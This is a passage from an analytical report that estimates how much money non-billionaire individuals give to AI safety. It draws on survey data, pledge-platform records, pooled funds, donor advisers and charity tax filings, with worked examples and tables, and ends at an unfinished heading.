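The 12% figure is the relevant one for estimating dollars. It comes from multiplying the average gift in each group by the 429 people, which gives a total of about $3.47 million across all causes. Global health received about $1.7 million, four times as much as MIRI and LTFF combined. The code counts one global health fund under both "Global health + development" and "Other", so the true percentage is slightly higher than 12%.

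### From survey answers to dollars

Respondents reported giving $10.7 million in 2019 but named recipients for only about $3.5 million of it. The recipients of the other $7.2 million are unknown, so the estimate needs a low and a high case.

In the low case, none of the unnamed money went to AI safety. In the high case, it followed the same pattern as the named money, and 12% of it went to AI safety. The high case isn't a true maximum, because all $7.2 million could have gone to AI safety. That would be surprising, since the 20 largest donors in the 2016 survey gave mainly to poverty charities, above all the Against Malaria Foundation.

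The next step is to allow for people who didn't answer. Rethink Priorities did this for giving to all causes by making two assumptions:

1. People who took the survey but skipped the donation question gave half as much, on average, as those who answered. For every 100 people who answered, about 44 skipped it, so this raises the total by 22%.
2. Only 30% of the community took the survey. This is halfway between an estimate of 40% for highly engaged members and one of 20% for members of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, usually 10%. The total therefore has to be divided by 0.3.

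Together, the two adjustments multiply the reported total by about four, from $10.7 million to $43.6 million. Applying them to AI safety gives the following:

| | Low case, $ thousand | High case, $ thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to MIRI and LTFF | 418 | 418 |
| AI safety gifts among the unnamed money | 0 | 870 |
| Reported total | 418 | 1,288 |
| After adding people who skipped the question | 511 | 1,575 |
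| After adding people who skipped the survey | 1,705 | 5,250 |

The response rate is the least certain number here. If 40% of the community took the survey, both results fall by a quarter, and if 20% did, both rise by half. David Moss of Rethink Priorities let each assumption vary and put the community's giving to all causes between $41 million and $140 million, with a central estimate of $78 million. Combining his range with the low and high cases widens the AI safety figure to between $1.6 million and $17 million.

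Donations of $1.7 million to $5.25 million would be 4% to 13% of the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for the whole field. But Open Philanthropy alone listed $63 million of AI grants in 2019, compared with $4 million in 2018 and $16 million in 2020. If its 2019 grants were the only other money in the total, the share would be 2.6% to 7.7%, and adding other funders would lower it further.

The field has grown greatly since then. The same gifts from the same people in 2025, when large and pooled funds gave about $475 million to $600 million, would have been only about 0.3% to 1% of the total. So someone using old survey data could estimate the share at nearly 10% or at less than 1%, depending on which year's total they divide by.

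### When a large donor doesn't answer

One respondent to the 2019 survey reported an income of $70 million and donations of $3 million, according to a footnote in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*. Without that response, total reported donations would have been about $13.1 million instead of $16.1 million. The median would hardly have changed, because it depends only on the middle of the list.

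Suppose that in a community of 1,000 donors, 900 give $500 each, 90 give $10,000, eight give $100,000, one gives $1 million and one gives $2 million. Together they give $5.15 million, and the median gift is $500. If everyone except the largest donor answers a survey, the reported total is $3.15 million. If the two largest donors don't answer, it is $2.15 million, 58% below the true total, but the median is still $500.

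If 1,000 people each gave $500, the median gift would be $500 and the total would be $500,000. If a few of them gave far more, the total could be much larger, but the median would still be $500. A survey can therefore estimate the typical gift quite precisely while providing very little information about the total.

Scaling up for non-response doesn't solve this. Suppose each of the two largest donors has a 40% chance of answering, and the survey captures 40% of what everyone else gave. The researcher knows the response rate and divides the reported total by 0.4.

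| Which of the two largest donors answer | Chance | Reported total | Scaled-up estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | $0.86 million | $2.15 million |
| Only the $1 million donor | 24% | $1.86 million | $4.65 million |
| Only the $2 million donor | 24% | $2.86 million | $7.15 million |
| Both | 16% | $3.86 million | $9.65 million |

Weighted by probability, the estimates average $5.15 million, the true total. But a researcher runs the survey only once, and the most likely result is less than half of that. When the two donors do answer, the estimate is far too high, because scaling up adds one and a half nonexistent donors for each of them.

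The real AI safety figure has the same weakness. The 429 people who named recipients gave an average of $975 to MIRI and LTFF, with a standard deviation of $9,964. These two numbers are enough to put limits on the largest gift. Let x be each person's gift and M the largest one. The average and standard deviation imply that the sum of the squared gifts, Σx², is about 42.9 billion. No gift is larger than M, so Σx² can be at most M times Σx, the total of $418,403. Therefore

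M ≥ Σx² / Σx ≈ $103,000

The square of the largest gift also can't exceed the sum of all the squares, so M is at most about $207,000.

One person therefore gave between a quarter and a half of all the AI safety money that respondents named, while the median gift to MIRI and LTFF was $0. If that person had skipped the survey, the low case would have started from between $211,000 and $316,000 instead of $418,000. The adjustments multiply every reported dollar by about four, so this donor accounts for roughly $420,000 to $840,000 of the $1.7 million.

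### Who is missing

The survey is for people who identify with effective altruism, so donors who care about AI safety but don't consider themselves part of the movement are unlikely to take it. Some of them may give a great deal, and missing one large gift could leave out more money than the survey records. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI $15.6 million, more than all respondents to the 2020 survey reported giving to every cause in 2019. It isn't known whether that donor took the survey or belonged to the community.

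The survey probably also misses very rich people. Rethink Priorities assumed that billionaires were extremely unlikely to fill in the questionnaire. This doesn't matter here because their money belongs in L. But people with $50 million probably have similar reasons for not answering, and their gifts belong in N. The non-response adjustment accounts for them only if they are as likely to answer as everyone else.

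The questionnaire also took time to complete. Rethink Priorities' *Please take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020) estimated 20 minutes for the main section. In 2017 people could choose a shorter version with only the donation questions, but the organisers dropped it the following year to get fuller answers for their analysis, according to *EA Survey 2018 Series*. This removed the quickest way for busy people to report large gifts.

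Among people who took the survey, the bias may run in the opposite direction, since those who gave a lot may be more willing to answer a question about giving. Privacy concerns could have discouraged some people from answering in 2020, when the organisers began sharing responses, including names and email addresses, with the Centre for Effective Altruism unless people opted out. There is no sign of a large effect, since the share who left the donation question blank was slightly lower in 2020 than in the previous survey, when it was about 32%.

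Nobody checks the answers against receipts. The analysts removed one reported donation in the billions because they judged it implausible. But if a donor typed an extra zero and reported a $20,000 gift as $200,000, the answer would look plausible, and the adjustments would turn the $180,000 error into more than $700,000.

### Since 2020

The 2020 survey was the last to ask how much people gave. Moss explained in a reply to *Most recent EA giving prioritization survey*, a request for newer data, that the team wanted to shorten the survey and get more people to take it, so it stopped asking about gifts to individual charities. He said elsewhere that people find questions about income and donations sensitive, and that the community has other sources for total giving. No survey from 2025 or 2026 with donation amounts appears to have been published.

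The 2024 survey can still help estimate the AI share. About 1,850 of its 2,078 respondents answered the questions about causes. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, about the same as for global health and poverty. When respondents divided the community's resources among causes, they allocated an average of 35% to longtermist causes, which are concerned with humanity's long-run future. The published averages for all the categories add up to almost 106%, so they are approximate. AI risks and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings had risen steadily since they first appeared in the survey.

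The 35% figure doesn't measure the share of donations that goes to AI safety. Longtermist causes include more than AI, and people don't necessarily give in proportion to what they say is important. Respondents to the 2020 survey reported giving four times as much to global health as to MIRI and LTFF, but Moss noted that AI and global poverty were still ranked very similarly some years later.

The people who mainly give money also differ from those who mainly work on these problems. In 2024, 26.5% of respondents said that effective giving was their main approach to doing good. The figure was 38% among less engaged members and 17% among highly engaged ones, who are the most likely to rate AI risks highly. So the average donor in the community probably cares less about AI than the average respondent does. The share whose main career strategy was earning to give (choosing work partly for its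 pay in order to donate more) rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15% in 2024, but these figures don't show how much they gave or to whom.

The AI share of the community's donations has probably risen from 12% in 2019, because AI has become a higher priority, but it is probably still well below 35%. If the community still gave $43.6 million a year to all causes, 12% would be about $5.25 million for AI safety and 35% would be about $15 million.

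## Pledge records and donation platforms

The EA Survey stopped asking for amounts after 2020, but the pledge organisation Giving What We Can (GWWC) still records what people give. GWWC's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that about 20,000 donors and pledgers record more than $80 million in donations a year. Most of that money goes to causes other than AI safety, especially global health, and GWWC's categories don't separate AI safety from other catastrophic risks. AI safety probably receives between $4.5 million and $17 million of the total, depending on several assumptions.

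### Platform gifts and reported gifts

Anyone can donate through GWWC's platform, and GWWC handles the payment. Pledgers can also give elsewhere, such as directly to a charity, and enter the amount on a personal dashboard. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) calls the platform gifts "facilitated" and the dashboard entries "reported". GWWC can verify the platform gifts but mostly has to trust what pledgers enter.

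Recurring entries are the least reliable. A pledger who gives every month can set up a report that repeats automatically. Until recently, these reports continued even after the gifts had stopped, unless the pledger ended them. Recurring entries made up about 20% of the pledge donations in the 2023–2024 evaluation, or some $13 million. GWWC now counts them only if the pledger has confirmed them within the past 12 months.

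The platform data had a smaller gap. Until GWWC separated from its former parent, Effective Ventures, in 2024, its database missed gifts of shares, payroll donations and payments from donor-advised funds. Whitfield added 8% to the total for people without a pledge, based on how common these gifts were after the separation.

### Pledgers who report nothing

Pledgers don't have to report their gifts, and many stop reporting them. Whitfield found that 59% of new pledgers record a donation in their first year, but only about 30% do after five years. One commenter calculated that 35% of pledgers had not reported any gifts by February 2023. Giving What We Can replied that many of its most engaged pledgers don't record their donations.

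To estimate how much giving was missing from its records, GWWC asked samples of pledgers what they had given and compared the answers with those records. The main survey, about gifts in 2023, implied that true giving was 115% of recorded giving. Other results for ordinary pledgers ranged from 108% to 129%, and a separate survey of the largest pledgers gave 102%. Whitfield combined these into an overall figure of 114%. That figure could easily be wrong, because it depends on a few respondents who had recorded little or nothing but said they had made large gifts.

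GWWC also followed up with people who had recorded nothing for 2023 and had not answered the first survey. None of those who reported an amount had donated to highly effective charities that year. One other respondent believed they had but couldn't say how much. If these people were typical, only about 5% of the pledgers with no recorded gifts had donated to highly effective charities. The sample was very small, and people who give a lot but don't credit GWWC may be especially unlikely to answer its emails. Still, the result suggests that pledgers who neither record gifts nor answer surveys donate much less than one would expect from how many of them there are.

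### Very large donors

Whitfield's total for pledge donations in 2023 and 2024 was $66.7 million, or about $76 million after the 14% correction. The total leaves out four pledgers who had recorded more than $1 million a year on average. Whitfield was estimating how much giving GWWC had caused, and the survey of the largest pledgers suggested that it had little effect on donors at this level. Of the 29 people contacted, 14 completed the survey, and the two respondents who gave more than $1 million a year both said that GWWC had made no difference to their giving.

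The cutoff was much lower for people without a pledge. GWWC contacted nine of them who had each given between about $140,000 and $530,000 through the platform in 2024. Five answered, and only one had given more because of GWWC, about $4,000 more. Whitfield therefore excluded donors without a pledge from any year in which they gave $140,000 or more. This removed about $20 million, or 45% of the non-pledge donations.

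These exclusions make sense for measuring GWWC's impact, but an estimate of N should add the large donors back, because N includes a non-billionaire's gifts whatever prompted them. GWWC's headline figure for 2025, $16 million in value for highly effective charities, is also the wrong number to use because it includes only donations that GWWC believes it caused. It is about a fifth of what people recorded.

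Adding the large donors back requires deciding which of them are billionaires. One anonymous person gave about $10 million through the platform in 2024, and GWWC couldn't contact them for its survey. Some pledgers may be billionaires too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the 10% pledge as a student, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). Anything he gives now belongs in L.

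Recorded giving is also very concentrated. Giving What We Can found that fewer than 1% of its donors, or dozens of people, gave half of the money it recorded from 2020 to 2022. Hundreds of others gave the next 40%. If $80 million from 20,000 people followed the same pattern, the remaining donors would have given about $8 million in total, or roughly $400 each, for all causes. The pattern may be less extreme now, because donors giving between $10,000 and $100,000 gave more in total than any other bracket in 2025.

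### The share for catastrophic risks

GWWC's evaluation for 2020–2022 divided the money as follows.

| Cause | Pledge donations | Non-pledge donations |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human wellbeing | 65% | 43% |
| Creating a better future | 11% | 15% |
| Improving animal welfare | 7% | 13% |
| Multiple or unknown | 17% | 29% |

AI safety falls under the category "creating a better future". Non-pledge donations averaged $21.6 million a year in that period, so the category's 15% share was about $3.2 million a year. If everything in the "multiple or unknown" row had also gone to this category, the figure would have been $9.5 million.

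The percentages cover only charities and funds that received more than $500,000 over the three years. Many small AI safety groups would have fallen below that line, so their donors are missing from the breakdown. The category was also broader than AI and seems to have included some climate work.

For 2023–2024, GWWC separated global catastrophic risks from climate change. Whitfield charted the results, but the charts exclude the same large donors as the rest of the evaluation, so their proportions may not hold for the full $80 million. Including the anonymous $10 million gift, which went to a climate fund, would have greatly changed the non-pledge chart. The charts are also less reliable for small charities, because GWWC classified the 100 largest recipients of pledge donations, which received 78% of the money, but used a random sample of 30 to represent all the others. GWWC's summary of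 its 2025 evaluation doesn't break the money down by cause.

Unofficial figures from late 2024 do include the large donors. Someone with access to the platform's data posted rough totals for the previous year in an online discussion and warned that nobody had double-checked them.

| Cause | Gifts through the platform in a year, $ million |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 13 |
| Global health and wellbeing | 10 |
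| Animal welfare | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 |
| Effective giving and effective altruism | 2 |
| Unknown | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **34** |

The total is close to the roughly $30 million that Moore reports for GWWC in 2025, so the figures are probably about right. Catastrophic risks received 12% of the money, or 17% excluding the $10 million climate gift.

### From catastrophic risks to AI safety

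Only part of the $4 million was for AI. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* shows that Giving What We Can's catastrophic-risk category includes Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Both funds pay for work on several risks, and the category also includes NTI | bio, a biosecurity group, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. If between half and three quarters of the money went to AI safety, the platform raised about $2 million to $3 million for it.

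The platform figures leave out what pledgers gave elsewhere. Pledgers and donors gave over $80 million in 2024, according to Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* (2025). Subtracting the $34 million that went through the platform leaves about $46 million that pledgers reported giving in other ways, though this is approximate because the two figures cover slightly different periods.

The most recent percentages for pledge donations are from 2020–2022, and they allow three estimates:

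- **Low:** 11% of the reported gifts went to catastrophic risks, and half of all the catastrophic-risk money went to AI safety.
- **Middle:** the money with multiple or unknown causes was split in the same way as the rest, which raises the 11% to about 13%, and three quarters of the catastrophic-risk money went to AI safety.
- **High:** all the money with multiple or unknown causes went to catastrophic risks, which raises the 11% to 28%, and every dollar for catastrophic risks went to AI safety.

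| $ million a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts through the platform | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Gifts reported from elsewhere | 2.5 | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| **AI safety total** | **4.5** | **7.6** | **16.9** |

The high case is very unlikely, since some of the unclassified money surely went to other causes. The middle case is more realistic, although its assumption of three quarters is a guess. $7.6 million is about 1.3% to 1.6% of the $475 million to $600 million that came from large and pooled funds in 2025.

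Adding 14% to the pledge donations to correct for missing reports would raise the middle estimate by less than $1 million. But the biggest pledger recorded about $7 million in donations in 2023, and the middle estimate would nearly double if a donor of that size gave only to AI safety. The estimate also includes gifts to pooled funds, so adding it to those funds' own totals would count some money twice.

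### The 2026 memo on effective giving

Other organisations raise money for charities that they consider especially effective. Moore, who works at GWWC, collected figures from this network of more than 70 groups, which moved about $2 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounted for about $1 billion and GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities, for about $490 million. The rest moved another $490 million, up from $340 million in 2024.

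About 20% of that last $490 million, or $98 million, went to reducing catastrophic risks. Moore's percentage is a rough estimate made with help from the AI model Claude. If it is rounded to the nearest five points, the amount could be anywhere from $86 million to $110 million. The share was about 30% in 2024, but 30% of $340 million is $102 million, so the dollar amount hardly changed and most of the network's growth went to other causes.

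It would be easy to mistake the $98 million for donations from ordinary people. Counting all of it as non-billionaire money for AI safety would make the share roughly 16% to 21% of the 2025 total. But much of it came from a few wealthy people:

| Organisation | Moved in 2025, all causes | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | about $180 million | Mainly entrepreneurs |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | about $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
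| Longview Philanthropy | about $30 million | Mostly wealthy clients |
| Astralis Foundation | over $10 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Navigation Fund | over $10 million | A large funder |

SFF and Longview give nearly all their money to catastrophic risks, so they probably account for around $60 million of the $98 million. Astralis adds at least $10 million if all its grants were for such risks, and Sentinel Bio, which makes biosecurity grants, adds more than $5 million. That leaves at most about $23 million for Founders Pledge, the Navigation Fund, GWWC, the Long-Term Future Fund and every national platform. A tenth of Founders Pledge's money would be $18 million of that, although some of its members are surely not billionaires, and their gifts belong in N.

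Like GWWC's donations, the $98 million included money for biosecurity and other risks, so the amount for AI safety was even smaller.

Moore's figures also leave out some AI safety money. Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund didn't share their totals for 2025, though the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts their combined total at $45 million. Moore counts only money that donors paid into an organisation's own accounts and that then went to a destination recommended or funded by an impact-focused evaluator. Advisers can recommend gifts that never pass through their accounts, which may explain why Moore lists Longview at about $30 million when one of its staff attributed $60 million to AI alone. Donations made directly to a small research group, without advice, would usually be missing too.

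Moore estimates that about 86,000 people gave through the network in 2025, up from 69,000 a year earlier. The estimate is order-of-magnitude, because some groups didn't report their numbers and a person who gives through two organisations is counted twice. Dividing the $490 million by 86,000 gives an average of about $5,700, but that average includes Tallinn's money, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary donors give.

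### National platforms

National fundraising organisations are a better place to look for small and mid-size donors. They raised about $64 million in 2025, up from $44 million in 2024. Effektiv Spenden, which serves Germany, Austria and Switzerland, raised more than half of the 2025 total, about $35 million, up from about $25 million the year before. Doneer Effectief in the Netherlands raised more than $5 million, and groups in Norway, Sweden, Spain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised at least $1 million each.

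These totals cover all causes. Effektiv Spenden and some of the others let donors support AI safety, but no amounts for those funds appear to be public.

On GWWC's platform, 17% of the money went to catastrophic risks, excluding the large climate gift. If the same share of the national platforms' $64 million did, and three quarters of that was for AI safety, they raised roughly $8 million for AI safety. That is probably too high, because European fundraisers tend to emphasize climate change more. If only 5% went to catastrophic risks and half of that was for AI safety, they raised $1.6 million for it.

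Some donations made through Effektiv Spenden are also in GWWC's records. A German pledger who gives €1,000 through Effektiv Spenden and enters it on the GWWC dashboard appears in both organisations' totals. Adding the two totals would therefore count such donations twice, and outsiders can't work out the size of the overlap without donor-level data from both organisations.

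## Pooled funds and donor advisers

Many of the people in GWWC's records give to a pooled fund, which combines many people's money and decides where to send it. Larger donors can also use an adviser, who recommends charities and may never handle the money. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Manifund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and Longview together moved about $80 million for AI safety in 2025, after subtracting the overlap between AISTOF and Manifund, but they publish much less about whose money it was.

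### From a fund's income to its grants

A pooled fund is both a recipient and a funder, so its grants have to be divided according to where its income came from. Suppose a fund grants G dollars, individuals supplied a fraction d of its income, and billionaires supplied a fraction b of the individuals' money. The part of the grants that belongs in N is then

n = G × d × (1 − b)

LTFF has published d, the share of its income that comes from individuals, for some years. None of the funds in this section publishes b, the share of that individual money that comes from billionaires, and b can matter more. For example, a fund might grant $6 million and get half its income from individuals, with $1 million coming from 2,000 people who give $500 each and $2 million from one person. If that person is worth $2 billion, b is two thirds and only $1 million of the grants belongs in N. If that person is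 worth $200 million, b is zero and the full $3 million belongs in N. The fund could correctly call the money "direct donations" in both cases, because the phrase only means that the money didn't come from an institution.

### Who paid for LTFF's grants

In 2022, LTFF got about 40% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, about 50% from direct donations and the rest from other institutions, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. SFF has been a significant donor to LTFF, so some of the institutional money was probably Tallinn's.

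The 2023 figures are less complete. LTFF granted $6.67 million across all causes and received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, equal to 46% of that amount. The other 54% came from individuals, other institutions and any savings from earlier years, in unknown proportions. This is roughly consistent with what EA Funds, the organisation that ran LTFF, said in 2023, that most of the fund's money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy.

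That August, the two organisations tried to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a match, paying $2 for every $1 that others gave to LTFF, up to $3.5 million over six months. Outside donors therefore supplied a third of the money given under the match.

Some of the outside donors may have been large. Open Philanthropy's matching excluded only funders who gave more than $5 million a year to LTFF and its sister fund for community building, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. A billionaire who gave LTFF $1 million and little to anyone else would have qualified.

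EA Funds had expected LTFF to raise about $120,000 a month from the public. But according to an EA Funds update, the match was full by 21 December, which implies that outside donors gave $1.75 million in about five months, nearly three times the expected rate. The match and end-of-year giving probably explain some of the increase, and one or two large gifts could explain the rest.

No breakdown of LTFF's donors for 2024 or 2025 appears to be public, and EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* says only that Open Philanthropy is the largest institutional donor. If individuals supplied between a third and a half of LTFF's money in 2025, they paid for about $0.4 million to $0.6 million of its $1.16 million in grants. LTFF has the best-documented sources of any fund in this section, but it was so small by 2025 that even a large error in the individuals' share would barely change N.

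The number of people who gave is also unclear. EA Funds tracks "monthly active donors", the number of unique people who gave in a given month. Adding up a year of these figures would count a monthly donor 12 times. The public chart of donations is incomplete. It was built around gifts made through GWWC's platform, and staff have explained that some of the largest donors pay in other ways, so the missing gifts tend to be large.

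Moore reports that EA Funds raises money mainly through GWWC's donation system, so most of LTFF's small donors are already in the GWWC figures and shouldn't be counted again.

### The end of LTFF

In August 2026 LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund, which had granted just under $35 million since 2017. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* explains that other grantmakers now do similar work and that the managers had other valuable uses for their time. Some of the grants they most wanted to make were also legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

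LTFF had about $3.7 million left, more than three times what it granted in all of 2025. The managers assigned about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so was a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and accepts donations of any size.

Lightcone Commons makes LTFF donors' money harder to follow, because funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose LTFF and a funder giving away nine times as much both want a project to receive $100,000. LTFF pays $10,000. If individuals supplied half of LTFF's money, $5,000 of the grant came from them, but a tally of Lightcone Commons would show a grant from two institutions. The same $5,000 could also appear in GWWC's records for an earlier year and in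 LTFF's own accounts.

At about the same time, small donors are losing another pooled fund, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which will make its last round of grants in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. GWWC had been dividing its own catastrophic-risk fund's money between LTFF and the Longview fund. From October it allocates the money based on new evaluations, and some may go to work on nuclear weapons risk. A drop in small AI safety donations on GWWC's platform after 2026 could therefore mean that donors had moved elsewhere, or that GWWC had spread their money over other risks.

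### Manifund and its regrantors

Manifund is unusually open about its grants. Anyone can see how much a project raised, and often why people supported it. It can be much harder to find out whose money it was, mainly because of regranting. Donors who are less familiar with AI safety fund budgets of $100,000 or more, and Manifund lets people who know the field, called regrantors, decide how to spend them.

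Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists a $200,000 grant to the research group Forethought beside the name of Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. Nanda chose the grant, but the money wasn't necessarily Nanda's. Regrantors' own comments can be just as unclear about whose money they gave. Of two grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, Marius Hobbhahn described his $25,000 as about half of "my remaining regranting funding", while Lauren Mangla wrote of having "donated $50k via Manifund". Manifund lists both under regranting. Treating every named regrantor as the donor would wrongly put the whole programme in N.

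In 2026, Manifund began letting people join as self-funded regrantors. These regrantors give away their own money, so their grants count toward N if the donor is worth less than $1 billion.

Manifund raised $2.25 million for the 2025 regranting budgets. The public list of grants doesn't show who provided this money, so b is unknown for it. The programme year ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The individual grants show that about $1.1 million of the $2.0 million spent went out in 2025, and one grantee, Forethought, received over 40% of the 2026 amount.

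Manifund's $5.9 million for 2025 then divides roughly as follows:

| Source | 2025, $ million |
|---|---|
| AISTOF | 1.75 |
| Regranting budgets, April to December | 1.1 |
| Everyone else | 3.0 |

The last row covers people giving on the site with their own money, but it could also include other funds and any regrants made before April. The public pages don't have enough information to separate these from individual donations.

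The regrantors' seven largest projects raised about $1.17 million, of which about $1.04 million came from regrantors. The remaining 11% came from other people or funds, and most of that went to Lightcone Infrastructure. These projects are probably not typical, because regrantors often look for work that nobody else has funded. But they show that a project can have a public fundraising page and still depend almost entirely on a few delegated budgets.

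### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

AISTOF's manager, JueYan Zhang, spent a decade earning to give in the hedge-fund industry. Schmidt Sciences' older profile, *JueYan Zhang*, reports more than $10 million raised since September 2023. The total had passed $30 million when AISTOF wrote its Manifund profile.

The Manifund profile *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* mentions more than 150 grants and shows that AISTOF has given $4.6 million to 46 projects through the site. Up to about a third of its grants are therefore public on Manifund, but they make up no more than about 15% of the money it has raised.

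Even a full list of grants would not identify the donors. According to a rough description of AISTOF from March 2025, which its writer later marked as out of date, the fund works with people who donate $100,000 to $10 million a year. If that is right, its estimated $15 million for 2025 could have come from 50 people giving $300,000 each, who would almost certainly belong in N, or from two people giving $7.5 million each, who might not.

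Zhang also recommends some grants for SFF, whose money comes mainly from Tallinn, so Zhang's choice of a grant doesn't show whether non-billionaires paid for it.

### What advisers publish about their donors

Advisers know roughly how rich their clients are, but they publish little of it.

| Organisation | Number of donors | Money, all causes unless noted | Clues about wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview, public fund | 2,171 in 2025 | $1.5 million in 2025 | Average of about $690 each |
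| Longview, private AI fund | Not published | $20 million raised by September 2025 | For people giving over $100,000 |
| Founders Pledge | Not in Moore's memo | About $300 million in 2025 | Mainly entrepreneurs |
| Coefficient Giving, outside donors | Over 20 for AI safety | Over $200 million in 2025 | Invites people giving $250,000 a year or more |

*Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025, about 2% of all the money Longview directed that year. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations. Counting the money this fund received instead of the money it granted would add $8.9 million to the total for those months. Longview offers the fund's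 report to people considering gifts of over $100,000.

Some of Longview's contacts are certainly very rich. In 2025 its nuclear team organised a summit for philanthropists, including signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. But this doesn't show how much of Longview's AI money comes from billionaires.

Founders Pledge's AI safety funding is even harder to estimate, because there is no public figure for AI's share of its giving. Moore shows its giving rising from about $25 million in 2022 to $180 million in 2025, counting only gifts to evaluator-backed charities. Including other charities, the 2025 total was about $300 million. Every 1% of that total that went to AI safety would be $3 million, more than twice LTFF's grants for the year. Some AI safety money could easily be in the $120 million that Moore leaves out, because a new research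 group may not have an evaluator's recommendation yet.

Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 AI safety donors in October 2025. If 20 donors each gave $250,000 a year, the total would be $5 million, and if they each gave $2 million, it would be $40 million. Coefficient has published nothing about these donors that would distinguish between the two cases.

Coefficient generally advises people on their own giving and doesn't pool their money. One reason is that policy groups can benefit from funders who match their politics or location, such as conservative donors for a conservative group or European donors for a group working on European policy. Some of these gifts go straight to the charity, so they don't appear in any fund's accounts.

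Coefficient can also connect clients with Longview and AISTOF, which creates a risk of double counting. If a client gives AISTOF $1 million on Coefficient's advice and AISTOF spends it through Manifund, the same $1 million could appear in three organisations' totals.

### Why Longview has two totals for 2025

Moore's total for Longview is about $30 million for all causes, half of what a Longview staff member attributed to AI safety alone. The figures most likely differ because Moore counts only money paid into an organisation's own accounts.

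Longview's published fund totals fit this explanation quite well. The Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million and the Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million, which leaves about $8.5 million for Longview's other private funds and for whatever the Frontier AI Fund raised in the last three months of the year. The match is approximate because the $20 million includes December 2024. If this explanation is right, the staff member's figure also includes gifts that clients sent directly to charities on Longview's advice.

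If so, at least half of the $60 million never passed through Longview's accounts. The $30 million covers nuclear and other work as well as AI, so the fraction was probably higher.

Moore also requires that money go to a recommended charity, which excludes 40% of Founders Pledge's total. This requirement probably matters less for Longview, which is itself an evaluator and recommends the grants its clients make. But timing could explain some of the gap. Giving Green, a climate fundraiser in the same $30 million group, received about $50 million from one anonymous donor in 2025 but reported about $30 million, because it planned to spread the grants over two years. Longview may also count a client's commitment before the client pays it.

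The $60 million figure is better for the total because money that goes straight from a client to a charity is still AI safety funding. It is less useful for N because nobody outside Longview can see who made those direct gifts, and a charity that announces one may not mention Longview.

### The donors between the platforms and the billionaires

Someone who gives $400,000 a year on an adviser's recommendation may appear in neither a donation platform's records nor a foundation's published grants. Platform records include small gifts, such as $500 given through GWWC, and billionaires who fund AI safety usually have known fortunes and often have foundations that publish their grants. Employees of AI companies who have recently become rich are probably among the donors who give through advisers.

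Most people giving at this level are not billionaires. A donor who gives away 1% of their wealth each year needs $25 million to give $250,000. Gift size is weaker evidence of whether the largest donors are billionaires, because someone giving $10 million a year would be worth $1 billion if they gave 1% of their wealth but only $200 million if they gave 5%.

These donors could be the largest part of N even if they supplied only a small share of the money that funds and advisers move. Longview and AISTOF together moved about $75 million for AI safety in 2025. If non-billionaires supplied 10% of that, they gave $7.5 million, about the same as the middle estimate for everyone in GWWC's records. If they supplied 25%, they gave nearly $19 million, more than the high estimate. Neither figure includes donations through Founders Pledge or by people who give directly on Coefficient's advice.

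If Longview had one or two clients like Giving Green's $50 million donor, and they were billionaires, everyone else's gifts could be a small part of the $75 million. A 10% share from everyone else still seems quite easy to reach, since 30 people giving $250,000 each would be enough.

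## Fundraising campaigns and tax filings of recipient organisations

Most of the records above miss gifts made directly to a research group. The groups know what they received, so one can also estimate N from the bottom up by listing the AI safety organisations, finding out what each received from individuals, and adding the amounts. However, few organisations publish that figure. Three that ran public campaigns reported about $5.5 million in donations for 2025, and some of that came from institutions.

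American charities also file public tax returns, which cover many more organisations but leave out the donors' names. The public support percentage in these returns is an unreliable measure of ordinary giving, because it can be high for a charity that depends on a single billionaire and low for one that has no billionaire donors.

### From receipts to N

For each organisation i, let Rᵢ be all the donations it received in a year, Fᵢ the part from foundations, funds, governments and companies, and Bᵢ the part from billionaires giving in their own names. Then

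N = Σ (Rᵢ − Fᵢ − Bᵢ) + P

where P is the non-billionaire money that reached charities through pooled funds. P is a separate term because charities record those grants as fund money.

Suppose a charity receives $2 million in a year. A foundation gave $1.1 million, a large funder paid a $200,000 match, a pooled fund granted $50,000, employers matched $20,000 of their staff's gifts, and individuals gave the remaining $630,000. If $400,000 of that $630,000 came from one billionaire, the charity adds $230,000 to N, plus whatever part of the pooled fund's $50,000 came from non-billionaires.

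Charities usually announce only the total a campaign raised, which may include matching money and may leave out gifts from the rest of the year. Campaigns also tend to run over the new year, when many people donate, so one total can include gifts from two calendar years.

### What recent campaigns raised

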